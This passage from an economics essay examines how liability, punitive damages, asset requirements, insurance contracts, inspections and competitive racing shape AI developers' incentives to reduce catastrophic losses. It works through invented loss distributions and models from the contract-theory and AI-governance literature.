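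The $20 billion test suits a paper about what insurance can achieve, but it is too small to show whether liability gives developers enough reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A company that can pay for a $20 billion loss can still be judgment-proof against a loss of $1,000 billion. With assets of $500 billion, it would bear only 53 percent of A's expected loss. It would still reject D, which a developer with $50 billion would choose if it were cheap enough. Liability may therefore give the largest companies too little incentive to prevent losses and lead smaller ones to choose the wrong option.

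Future profits reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the owners would lose a valuable business in a bankruptcy, its whole market value is at stake, so *W* is larger than the company's cash and equipment. But this value is still finite, and in a young company it may rest mostly on hoped-for profits. Trout notes that the start-ups were not yet profitable.

In the earlier paper, Trout argued that a legal cap far above $200 billion would reduce how much developers do without making them much more careful. Whether this is true depends on how safety effort changes the largest losses. In the invented example, raising a developer's assets from $200 billion to $1,000 billion adds $2 billion to its gain from moving to B, but only $0.4 billion to its gain from moving to C. Trout's view is plausible if the available safety work resembles C, but much less plausible if it resembles B.

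No court would be left to collect damages after extinction, so the developer would pay nothing, however rich it was. In Jones's model, liability therefore gives the developer no direct reason to prevent extinction, although its staff and owners have an obvious personal one. Trout answers that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

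### Punitive damages and negligence

Weil has proposed punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, for near misses. These are cases where an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The developer would in effect pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still had the money.

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that, with frequency effort, punitive damages can fully correct an injurer's incentives only if its assets are at least as large as the average harm from an accident. Under A, the average accident causes $53.2 billion in harm, so a developer with $50 billion in assets falls just short. If a court took all of the developer's assets after every accident, the developer would expect to pay $5 billion, close to the expected loss of $5.32 billion.

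Damages this harsh would make the developer care only about the number of accidents. Its gain from moving to B would be $2.5 billion, close to society's $2.66 billion. But its gain from moving to D would rise from $0.115 billion to $3 billion, even though D harms the public. It would also lose $1 billion by moving to E, the best distribution for society. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that punitive damages also backfire when effort reduces the severity of accidents, because they make it more expensive to remain solvent, so more injurers let the harm exceed their assets.

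Damages confined to near misses should do less of this, since they would apply only to accidents that revealed a danger of catastrophe, and not to the many that didn't. But a court would have to estimate the probability and size of a loss that never happened. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest point out that even for ordinary punitive damages, courts would need to know the full distribution of harm and each injurer's assets.

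They prefer a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires the safety work behind B, which costs $0.5 billion. Under strict liability, a developer with $50 billion would refuse, since the work saves it only $0.285 billion. Under the negligence rule, doing the work frees it from an expected payment of $0.57 billion, so it would comply. The rule works only if courts know which safety work to require. If courts judged care by the number of accidents, a developer could escape liability by choosing D.

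### Asset requirements

A government could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements may improve decisions about how much care to take and whether to engage in a risky activity. But they may also shut out parties with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. An asset requirement for AI developers could exclude a small company with a safe product while admitting a rich one with a dangerous product.

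Compulsory insurance is the main alternative to asset requirements. Trout reports that, in theory, asset requirements may work better when injurers mainly control the probability of an accident, and insurance may work better when they mainly control its size.

Under dominance, an asset requirement cannot reduce the effort of a developer that meets it, if safety spending does not count against the developer's assets. When the distributions cross, a requirement that is too low can do harm. Raising a developer's assets from $1 billion to $10 billion more than triples its gain from choosing D. The requirement would have to be $107.5 billion to remove that gain entirely, and few developers could meet it.

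## Hidden effort, insurance and contracts

Compulsory insurance compensates victims with money the developer may not have, but it can also weaken the developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a developer in A pays a fixed premium for full cover. The safety work behind B costs $0.5 billion and would lower expected losses by $2.66 billion, but the developer would not do it because the insurer would keep the whole saving. This is moral hazard, in which care weakens because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken. An insurer that could observe the safety work could cut the premium by, say, $1 billion in return for it, and both would gain. An insurer that observes only losses has to infer effort from them, and first-order dominance does not make that inference simple.

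### Ge and Zhu's insurance model

Ge and Zhu study this problem for a company whose AI system diagnoses Covid-19. The company's effort, *a*, is collecting training data, which costs it c(a). The insurer sees the loss, *x*, but not the effort. The loss also depends on θ, the unpredictability of the system's decisions. Ge and Zhu drop θ and work with F(x|a), which they assume rises with effort at every loss. This is slightly stricter than first-order dominance, which lets effort leave some probabilities unchanged.

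The contract has two terms, a premium π and a coverage level ρ, the share of each loss that the insurer pays. A company with initial wealth *w* ends the period with

w − c(a) − π − (1 − ρ)x,

and the insurer gains π − ρx. The insurer chooses the terms that give it the highest expected profit, subject to two constraints:

- **Participation.** The company's expected utility must reach some minimum, such as what it would get without insurance.
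- **Incentives.** The effort that the insurer plans for must be the effort that the company would choose for itself under the contract.

If the insurer can see effort, only the first constraint matters. Full cover then suits both sides at any premium between E[x] and (1/ε) × ln E[e^(εx)], where ε measures the developer's aversion to risk. With ε at 0.001 per billion dollars, the range is $5.32 billion to $8.87 billion for a developer in A, and $2.66 billion to $4.45 billion for one in B.

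Ge and Zhu split the loss into a part that effort controls and a part that it does not:

x = D × (l_AI + l_θ).

*D* is the number of users. The first loss in the brackets comes from wrong diagnoses. By Ge and Zhu's figures, a false alarm costs $216, because the patient works less productively from home for five days. A missed infection costs $4,684, mostly because the patient infects colleagues. More training data make both errors rarer. The second loss comes from θ, which the company cannot control. Ge and Zhu expect this loss to shrink as people learn more about AI, so premiums should fall over time even if the company's effort stays the same. They also assume that the two losses are independent, so the dominance that effort produces in the first still holds when the second is added.

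When effort is hidden, a risk-neutral company minimises

c(a) + (1 − ρ) × D × p(a) × ($216 + $4,684),

where p(a) is the rate of each kind of error. In an invented case with 100,000 users, $2 million of extra data cuts the error rate from 10 to 8 percent and so lowers expected losses by $9.8 million. If the insurer covers half of each loss, the company saves $4.9 million and buys the data. If the insurer covers 90 percent, the company saves only $0.98 million and does not. The most cover that still leaves it willing to buy the data is about 80 percent.

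The model holds the number of users fixed when effort changes. If better accuracy raised the number of users from 100,000 to 130,000, the expected loss from errors would rise from $49 million to $51 million, and F would no longer rise with effort at every level of loss. Multiplying one random loss by *D* also means that every user suffers the same error at once. This assumption fits a flaw shared by every copy of a system, but isolated misdiagnoses would partly average out across users.

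### Holmström's formula

Ge and Zhu's insurer pays the same share of every loss. A better contract might treat small and large losses differently, and Holmström worked out in 1979 what the best one looks like. With two levels of effort and a risk-neutral insurer, it satisfies

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × [1 − p(x | low effort) / p(x | high effort)].

Here s(x) is the wealth the developer has left after a loss of *x*, and u′ is the value the developer places on one more dollar, which falls as it gets richer. The constant λ is set so that the contract is just attractive enough to accept, and μ is set so that high effort is just worthwhile. If μ were zero, the developer would have the same wealth after every outcome, which is what a risk-neutral insurer would offer if it could see effort. Because μ is positive, the developer keeps more after outcomes that are more likely under high effort and less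 after outcomes that are more likely under low effort.

The best contract therefore looks as if the insurer were using the loss as evidence about effort. Holmström called this "quite surprising" in his Nobel lecture, because in the model the insurer already knows how much effort its contract will induce.

The table applies the formula to three of the invented distributions. The developer chooses between A and one alternative, the insurer pays for every loss, and the extra effort costs the developer the equivalent of about $40 million. The developer has logarithmic utility and ends the period with $50 billion on average. Each figure is how much worse off the developer is than if there had been no loss.

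| Contract that induces | Penalty after a $1 billion loss ($ billion) | After $10 billion | After $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| E | −0.77 (a bonus) | 0.87 | 3.52 |

For B, the penalty is the same after every accident. Holmström proved that when care changes only the chance of an accident, a risk-neutral insurer should charge a deductible and cover the rest of the loss, because once an accident has happened, its size adds no evidence about care.

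For C, the penalty shrinks as the loss grows. The safety work prevents few catastrophes, so a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the developer skipped the work. For E, the developer earns a bonus after a $1 billion loss, because early shutdowns are a sign that the safeguard is in place.

The last two contracts are impractical as they stand. Under the contract for C, a developer that had just caused a $1 billion loss would gain $0.46 billion by letting it grow to $10 billion. Under the contract for E, a developer could profit by staging small accidents. Holmström also noted that when the insured can choose whether to report a loss, the penalty cannot exceed the loss itself, because the insured would otherwise pay for the loss quietly instead of claiming. An insurer would probably settle for penalties that never fall as losses grow, and accept that they give the developer less incentive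 for the risk it bears.

### When a larger loss is worse news

C satisfies first-order dominance, so dominance alone does not make a larger loss stronger evidence of neglect. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that smaller losses are always more favourable evidence about effort than larger ones exactly when the strict form of the likelihood-ratio order holds. One observation is more favourable than another if, whatever an observer believed beforehand, the resulting beliefs about effort first-order dominate those the other would produce.

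Suppose a regulator initially thinks a developer is equally likely to have made low or high effort. The table gives the probability of high effort after each outcome, if high effort would have produced B, C or E.

| High effort produces | No loss | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 51% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| C | 51% | 30% | 38% | 47% |
| E | 49% | 59% | 42% | 29% |

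Under C, a small accident is much stronger evidence of neglect than a catastrophe. The catastrophe is close to what Milgrom called neutral news, which leaves beliefs unchanged. A court would therefore be wrong to presume carelessness because the harm was enormous, though it might have other good reasons to order compensation. Under E, the presumption would be right for the two larger losses and wrong for the smallest.

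The same thing can happen when effort improves the outcome under every kind of luck. In one of Milgrom's examples, profit is effort (between 0 and 0.9) plus luck (either 0 or 1). A profit of 1.0 can come only from good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 must come from bad luck and an effort of 0.1. The best contract may therefore pay less for the higher profit.

### A continuous range of effort

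The incentive constraint is a single comparison when the developer chooses between two levels of effort, but when effort is continuous, the developer must prefer the planned level to every other. Economists usually replace these comparisons with a first-order condition, which requires that a slight change in effort make no difference to the developer's expected utility. This is safe only if expected utility has a single peak. Holmström assumed that the developer's best choice was unique and left open whether the assumption was justified.

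William Rogerson gave two conditions that are together sufficient for the first-order approach to be valid in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (1985). One is the likelihood-ratio order. The other, for gains, is that F is convex in effort. Because a loss is a negative gain, F(x|a) must instead be concave in effort at every *x* for losses. This is the diminishing-returns condition that Fagart and Fluet discuss.

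Under the likelihood-ratio order, the contract never leaves the developer better off after a larger loss, so each step up in loss lowers its utility or leaves it unchanged. As in the formula for expected disutility, these drops are multiplied by exceedance probabilities. The developer's expected utility is its utility after no loss, minus the sum of these products, minus the cost of effort. If every exceedance probability falls at a slowing rate as effort rises, and each unit of effort costs at least as much as the last, expected utility cannot have two separate peaks. Under the contract for C, the penalty is smaller for a $10 billion loss than for a $1 billion loss, so one of the drops is negative and the argument fails.

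Without concavity, a developer that considers only the next unit of effort can stop too early, as the sequence from A to C to B shows. Suppose a risk-neutral developer's contract requires it to pay a fine of $40 billion after a $1,000 billion loss and nothing after smaller ones, and each unit of effort costs $40 million. The first unit lowers the expected fine by $20 million and the second by $80 million. Considering only the next unit, the developer would make no effort, although two units together would leave it $20 million better off.

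Ian Jewitt's *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (1988) weakened the condition on the distribution. For losses, the weaker condition requires only that the expected loss above each threshold, the quantity compared by the increasing convex order, falls at a slowing rate as effort rises. In exchange, Jewitt restricted the likelihood ratio and the developer's utility function so that each further billion lost hurts the developer at least as much as the one before. The sequence from A to C to B also fails the weaker condition, because the expected loss above $10 billion falls by $0.495 billion with the first unit of effort and $1.98 billion with the second.

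### Rare, extreme penalties

James Mirrlees found in 1974 that an insurer who sees only outcomes can sometimes do almost as well as one who sees effort. In the simplest case, some losses occur only when the developer is careless. Suppose a careful developer's loss always lies between $1 billion and $2 billion, and a careless one's between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion. A severe enough penalty for any loss above $2 billion deters carelessness, and a careful developer never pays it.

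Mirrlees's result covers cases where no loss proves low effort, but very large losses come close to proving it. In an invented example, losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1 billion, and effort lowers the mean from $11 billion to $10 billion at a cost of $0.1 billion. A loss above $14 billion is 43 times as likely under low effort, and a loss above $16 billion is 290 times as likely. A penalty of $76 billion for losses above $14 billion is just enough to make effort worthwhile, and a careful developer expects to pay only $2.4 million. Moving the threshold to $16 billion reduces the expected payment to about $0.35 million, but the penalty has to rise to $350 trillion.

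No developer could pay a penalty of $350,000 billion. Mirrlees's scheme works best with unlimited penalties, but then there may be no best contract, because a rarer and harsher penalty can always improve on the last one. Holmström therefore limited payments to what each side owns, which he also considered more realistic. A judgment-proof developer cannot pay even moderate versions of these penalties, especially after a catastrophe has wiped out its assets.

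Mirrlees's idea is also poorly suited to catastrophes with heavy-tailed losses. In the earlier Pareto example, where effort halves the minimum loss, a careful developer pays the penalty half as often as a careless one, however high the threshold. So for the penalty to make effort worthwhile, the careful developer must expect to pay at least as much in penalties as the effort costs.

### Inspecting effort

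Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings no gain, because the agent can bear the whole outcome. A developer with limited assets cannot do this, since it may be unable to pay for all the losses it causes. For risk-neutral agents with limited liability, Poblete and Spulber (2011) showed that the best contract based on outcomes is either debt or a capped bonus, depending on how luck affects the returns to effort.

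Holmström proved that extra evidence about effort, however noisy, improves the contract if it is free to collect and adds information beyond the loss itself. In one of his examples, a repairman should earn less when a machine fails because of a component he controls than when it fails because of another component. An investigation into the cause of an AI accident could provide the same kind of evidence. Holmström added that even a tiny chance of inspection is enough if the inspector can observe effort exactly and penalties are high enough.

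Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, asked how much inspection is necessary when the worst penalty is losing one's pay. A company can follow a safety protocol or skip it. Skipping it saves money but causes harm with probability α, and the company then receives nothing. An inspector checks with probability β and also stops payment if the company has skipped the protocol. If the expected payment for safe work is *T*, skipping leaves the company with (1 − β)(1 − α)T, so it follows the protocol only if

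T × [1 − (1 − β)(1 − α)] ≥ the cost of the protocol.

In an invented case, T is $10 billion, the protocol costs $0.5 billion and α is 0.005. Without inspection, skipping the protocol saves the company $0.5 billion and lowers its expected pay by $0.05 billion, so the company skips it. An inspection probability of 4.5 percent is enough to make the company follow the protocol. If T were $5 billion, the probability would have to be about 9.5 percent. Fallah and Jordan prove that higher pay always allows less inspection, and that if harm is rare enough, no contract that pays a fixed share of the proceeds can secure safe behaviour without inspection.

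They also found that when inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses fewer of them and pays the company more. Companies therefore have a reason to make themselves hard to inspect. In one of their simulations, the companies differed only in how much they cost to inspect, and the inspector ignored many of the expensive ones and concentrated on the rest.

The model assumes that the protocol removes the danger completely and that inspections are never wrong, and neither is true of safety work on frontier AI. But it still shows why inspection matters more for catastrophes than for everyday faults. A company that causes frequent harm loses its pay often enough to have a reason to prevent it, while one that runs a small risk of a disaster will usually keep its pay anyway.

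### Insurers as inspectors

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose that insurers examine logs of AI agents' actions. Their method scores each action by features such as how irreversible it is and how much it could affect, and combines the scores with what the customer stands to lose. In a simulated portfolio, this reduced the average pricing error per task from $17,700 to $569. More accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. When the same scores triggered a human review or a restricted test run before a dangerous action, the average of the worst 5 percent of losses fell by 72 percent on 1,000 real logs from coding agents.

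The dollar losses in these tests come from the researchers' own rules, because no record of settled claims exists yet. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 resulting labels they reviewed, which supports the rules but not the size of the losses. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, and exclude agents that improve themselves or set their own goals. The logs also record how an agent behaves in use, but give little evidence of the effort that went into training the underlying model.

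Trout asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can influence clients' care through measures such as deductibles, inspections and refusing cover to those without basic precautions. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. In the studies Trout reviews, pollution insurance sometimes increased small, frequent spills but appeared to reduce catastrophic ones. Trout's explanation is that an insurer can learn from small claims as they arrive, but has to study a risk in advance if a single claim could ruin it.

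Trout therefore recommends requiring a few leading developers to insure specific catastrophic risks for at least $2 billion each, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. The policy would exclude everyday accidents. The invented distributions support this choice. The table compares an insurer that pays the first $2 billion of any loss with one that pays $2 billion only after a $1,000 billion catastrophe.

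| Invented distribution | Expected claims, any loss ($ million) | Expected claims, catastrophe only ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A (low effort) | 130 | 10 |
| B | 65 | 5 |
| C | 70 | 9 |
| D | 55 | 14 |
| E | 140 | 4 |

The first insurer would gain most by pushing the developer towards D, the worst distribution for the public, and away from E, the best. The second insurer would rank all five distributions as the public does, even though it pays only 0.2 percent of the catastrophic loss. So an insurer's inspectors can improve or worsen safety, depending on which losses its policy covers.

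The main objection is that insurers have almost no data on catastrophic AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it. These include a probability and severity that insurers can assess, largely independent losses, and a limit on the largest possible loss. It describes dependence on a few widely used AI models as the clearest new obstacle, because one fault could produce claims from many customers at once.

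Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but replies that they could still base premiums on visible features such as the scale of a company's operations. That would give a developer a reason to deploy less, but not to move from A to B. Trout also replies, more convincingly, that insurers can make specific precautions a condition of cover, as some cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. To do this, an insurer needs only good reason to think that a precaution makes catastrophes less likely, whereas Holmström's contract would require the probability of every loss under both levels of effort.

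Even that may be too much to expect for dangers nobody has thought of. Trout finds that insurers have priced recognised but uncertain risks, including nuclear accidents, fairly well, but have failed badly with unforeseen ones, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Trout therefore suggests a mandate should also require insurers to search systematically for new threats.

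## Competing developers and risk compensation

When an insurer or regulator persuades a developer to make more safety effort, the developer may use the extra safety to build a more capable system or release it to more people, and its rivals may respond. The claim that safety effort reduces risk can therefore mean either that extra effort improves the loss distribution while every other choice stays the same, or that it still does so after everyone has adjusted. Modellers usually assume dominance in the first sense, but most policy conclusions need it in the second.

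### Direct and total effects

Let *z* be the capability of the developer's system, *n* the scale of its deployment and *r* the choices of its rivals. The exceedance probability at a loss of *x* depends on all of these as well as on effort, *a*. If effort rises slightly and everyone adjusts, the exceedance probability P changes by

dP/da = ∂P/∂a + (∂P/∂z)(dz/da) + (∂P/∂n)(dn/da) + (∂P/∂r)(dr/da).

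The first term is the direct effect, and the others are the effects through capability, scale and rivals. Dominance at fixed choices means that the direct effect is not positive at any *x*, but it does not restrict the other terms. If a safer system leads the developer to increase capability or scale, and that increase makes large losses more likely, the sum can be positive at some *x*, in which case dominance fails for the total effect.

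Suppose extra safety effort would change the invented distribution A into B if capability stayed the same. The developer instead uses the extra safety to release a more capable system, which makes fewer everyday mistakes but can do more damage. The resulting distribution is D.

| Change in the chance of a loss | Above zero | Above $1 billion | Above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect (A to B) | −0.05 | −0.015 | −0.0025 |
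| Effect through capability (B to D) | −0.01 | 0 | +0.0045 |
| Total effect (A to D) | −0.06 | −0.015 | +0.002 |

The safety work halves every risk, exactly as its designers intended, but the developer's response makes the largest loss more likely than before.

Risk compensation is riskier behaviour in response to a safety measure. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard because risk compensation arises when a given action becomes less likely to cause harm. Even a developer that pays for every loss in full can engage in it.

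### One developer

Risk compensation can occur without competition. In a simple model, a single developer's system either causes a catastrophe or is safe. Researchers outside the company first do an amount *a* of safety work, and the developer then chooses its system's capability, *z*. The probability of survival is e^(−z/a), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work.

The developer values a catastrophe at zero and survival at z + u. Here *u* is the value of surviving without AI, and one unit of capability is whatever adds one unit of value. The developer therefore maximises

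e^(−z/a) × (z + u).

As capability z increases, the value of survival rises at a proportional rate of 1/(z + u), and the probability of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/a. The developer's best choice is where these rates are equal, at z = a − u. If a − u is negative, the developer releases nothing. Otherwise, the probability of survival is e^(−1 + u/a).

If *u* is zero, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. The probability of survival is then 1/e, or about 37 percent, however much safety work anyone does. Doubling the safety work leads the developer to double capability, which cancels the whole benefit.

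If *u* is positive, as it presumably is for most people, safety work makes survival less likely. The table shows an invented case where *u* is 1.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Survival if capability had stayed as in the row above | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 78% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 41% |

Raising safety work from 2 to 4 directly increases survival from 61 to 78 percent, but its effect through capability then lowers survival to 47 percent. With little safety work, the system is too dangerous to release, so nobody dies. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

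In this model, safety work raises survival only if *u* is negative, meaning that the developer would rather risk everything than live without AI. With *u* at −1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22 to 29 percent, but risk compensation still offsets part of the gain.

A developer gains capability by accepting a lower probability of survival, and safety work reduces how much survival it must give up. When safety work doubles, the developer can have twice the capability at the same risk. It may keep the same probability of survival, or give some of it up for even more capability. Similarly, when carrots become cheaper, a shopper may buy more carrots and the same number of potatoes, or buy fewer potatoes and even more carrots.

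#### When the offset is smaller

The extreme results depend on two assumptions. One is that safety work helps highly capable systems as much as modest ones, so that the probability of survival depends only on the ratio of *z* to *a*. The exact formula matters less. For example, if the probability of survival were 1 − (z/a)² and *u* were zero, it would be two thirds at the developer's best choice, whatever the value of *a*. But if safety work mainly protected systems of modest capability, making a system more capable would reduce the probability of survival by more than it did before the safety work. The developer could then choose a less capable system, and the total effect of the safety work would be larger than its direct effect.

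The other assumption is that more capability is always available and always worth having. Suppose capability in the invented case cannot exceed 3. Survival still falls to 47 percent as safety work rises to 4, but after that the developer has nothing more to gain from taking risks. Survival returns to 61 percent when safety work reaches 6 and rises to 83 percent when it reaches 16. Aviation also offers little to gain from taking more risk. Flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes, so airlines have little reason to offset further safety improvements.

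A developer that misjudges the risk does not necessarily compensate more. If it believed that researchers had done twice as much safety work as they had, survival with *u* at zero would be about 14 percent instead of 37 percent, but more safety work would still have no effect on survival. Misjudgement can do more harm when a measure looks more effective than it is, because the developer then responds to a benefit that doesn't exist. In that case, telling people how little the measure has achieved may be as valuable as the measure itself.

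If a developer would release the most capable system it could build whatever the risk, it does not compensate for safety work, and that work has only its direct effect. When AI systems were less dangerous, this was a strong reason to expect little risk compensation. It is a weaker reason now that Anthropic has delayed training its next model, partly for safety reasons. A developer that delays a model because of its dangers will probably delay it for less time if those dangers shrink. The shorter delay may be reasonable, but it offsets part of the safety gain.

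Some safety research also shows people how large the risks are. If developers disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one may go ahead while the others wait, so research that brings their estimates closer together can reduce risk even if it makes no system safer. Risk compensation also takes time, so the public gets the full direct effect of a safety improvement until a more capable system is released.

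### Rivals who trade safety for performance

A developer with rivals improves its chance of winning by accepting more risk. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which each company chooses a point on a curve of safety against performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, making systems safer at any given level of performance. But companies can then move along the new curve, giving up some safety for more performance, and competition can push them far enough to cancel the whole safety gain.

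The offset depends on how close companies already are to a performance boundary, beyond which extra performance is prohibitively costly. If they are at the boundary, a safety breakthrough always reduces risk. If they are far from it, a small breakthrough may achieve nothing, and total safety rises only once the breakthrough is large enough to bring them to the boundary. So safety research may do the most good when companies care little about safety, because they have not been limiting performance to reduce risk.

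An offset of more than 100 percent is possible but, according to Modeling Cooperation, very unlikely in practice. It requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for determining who wins the competition. The one-developer model makes a similar assumption about safety improvements, which is a reason to be cautious about its more extreme results.

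Stafford and colleagues model two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, each of which can use the most capable version it knows how to build, use a safer and weaker one, or wait until it knows more. A disaster costs each state 1, and losing the race costs an amount between 0 and 1 that they call enmity. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. The states' behaviour depends on the risk of disaster each time a state uses its most capable version:

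- Above about 20 percent, both states can wait, and if the one behind catches up, they use only the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind still waits, but both use the most capable version if it catches up.
- Below about 17 percent, both always use the most capable version they have.

A safety improvement that lowers the risk per attempt from just above 20 percent to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. Below 17 percent, neither state can become any less cautious, so further improvements reduce the overall risk. These results describe the safest equilibrium, and real rivals could do worse. Higher enmity never makes a race safer, but it means safety improvements start to reduce the overall risk sooner, because bitter rivals are already taking the largest risks.

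A cautious developer may also be unable to stay more cautious than its rivals. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), rivals choose how tightly to restrict a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and tighter restrictions make it less useful for competing. In any equilibrium where nobody randomises, they all choose the same restrictions, even if they differ in how much they want to win and how much they fear a catastrophe.

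### Cheaper computing power and richer developers

Safety research and capability research both need computing power, so it is not obvious whether giving developers more of it makes them safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that a developer's performance is proportional to

(computing power for performance)^β,

and that the odds against its causing a disaster are proportional to

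(computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ.

A higher θ means better systems are harder to make safe. If performance is fixed, using more computing power for safety always improves the odds of a safe outcome, so dominance holds at fixed choices. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance.

If a developer doubles the computing power it devotes to safety and to performance, the odds against disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve only if θ is less than 1. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. They rise to 10.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5, but fall to 7.6 to 1 if θ is 1.5, because the extra safety effort does not offset the added risk from higher performance.

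Jensen and colleagues find the same cutoff when identical developers choose how much computing power to buy and how to divide it. Making computing power more expensive raises safety if θ is greater than α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller. They could not solve the model algebraically, so they checked this and their other results numerically for many combinations of values.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to only one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can instead make disaster more likely. Even helping the developer that considers a disaster worse can increase the risk, because its less cautious rival may reduce its safety effort to keep up. For many parameter values, it is safer to subsidise the less cautious developer, which then faces less competitive pressure,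 while the cautious one gives up less safety in response.

The number of developers also affects what share of its resources each one spends on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

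In the model, when the number of firms is below a critical level, they expect to gain from achieving AGI even after allowing for the risk of doom. Above that level, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, yet they still race. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on doom risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the same critical number, because firms use some of them for safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are more. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, whereas many policy proposals would restrict computing power for everyone.

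This doom risk is conditional on someone achieving AGI, while a loss distribution covers a fixed period. The conditional risk can fall even as the chance of doom within that period rises. Suppose extra resources lower the chance that AGI ends in doom from 20 to 15 percent, but raise the chance that it arrives within ten years from 50 to 80 percent. The chance of doom within ten years then rises from 10 to 12 percent. A policy that makes AGI safer when it arrives can therefore fail the dominance test over a decade.

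Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices and a cautious public developer can sometimes help. If one firm can convincingly promise to go slowly, its rivals have less reason to rush. The last term in the formula for the total effect then adds to the benefit of safety effort instead of reducing it.

### When shared ruin drops out

A large enough disaster might seem certain to make rivals careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not, because a developer that waits can still suffer from a disaster its rival causes. If π is the probability that the system is safe, *V* the prize, *D* the cost of ruin to each of two developers and *I* the cost of deployment, and the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

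leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A developer prefers to lead when the first is greater than the second. The ruin term is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving V > I/π.

In a hypothetical example, π is 0.8, ruin would cost each developer $1,000 billion and deployment costs $100 billion. Each developer wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds $125 billion. But deployment has a positive expected payoff for the developer that deploys only if the prize exceeds $375 billion, and the two developers' combined expected payoff is positive only above $625 billion. Between $125 billion and $375 billion, they race to deploy even though both expect the outcome to be bad for them. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If ruin cost ten times as much, the $125 billion threshold would stay the same, but the $375 billion threshold would rise to $2,625 billion.

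The threshold I/π falls as π rises, so a safer system is worth deploying at a lower prize. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, so that π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time before deployment and λ is the speed of learning. Suppose that the prize starts at $125 billion and grows by 5 percent a year, deployment still costs $100 billion, and λ is 0.1 a year. The developers then deploy after 7.8 years, with a 46 percent chance of ruin. Doubling the speed of learning would cut that chance to 21 percent if they still waited 7.8 years, but they deploy after 4.9 years, with a 37 percent chance of ruin.

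So about two thirds of the benefit disappears. At deployment, π equals I/V. If the prize grows over time, deploying earlier means a smaller prize and therefore a higher π. In this version of Tan's race, faster safety research still lowers the probability of ruin, but by much less than its direct effect.

Developers that distrust each other have an additional reason to hurry. If each believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, ruin no longer cancels out of its decision. A developer that puts π at 0.8 for itself and 0.75 for its rival will deploy once the prize exceeds $62.5 billion instead of $125 billion. A larger *D* would lower the threshold further, so the developers most worried about a catastrophe could be in the greatest hurry.

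Tan proposes either making the deployer pay separately for ruin or giving the loser a share of the prize. In the first example, either a $2,000 billion penalty for an unsafe deployment or a 40 percent share for the loser would raise the threshold to $625 billion. As with other forms of liability, no developer could pay the full penalty. Tan therefore suggests that developers post a deposit and lose it if they deploy without safety certification, though the deposit would only reduce the problem.

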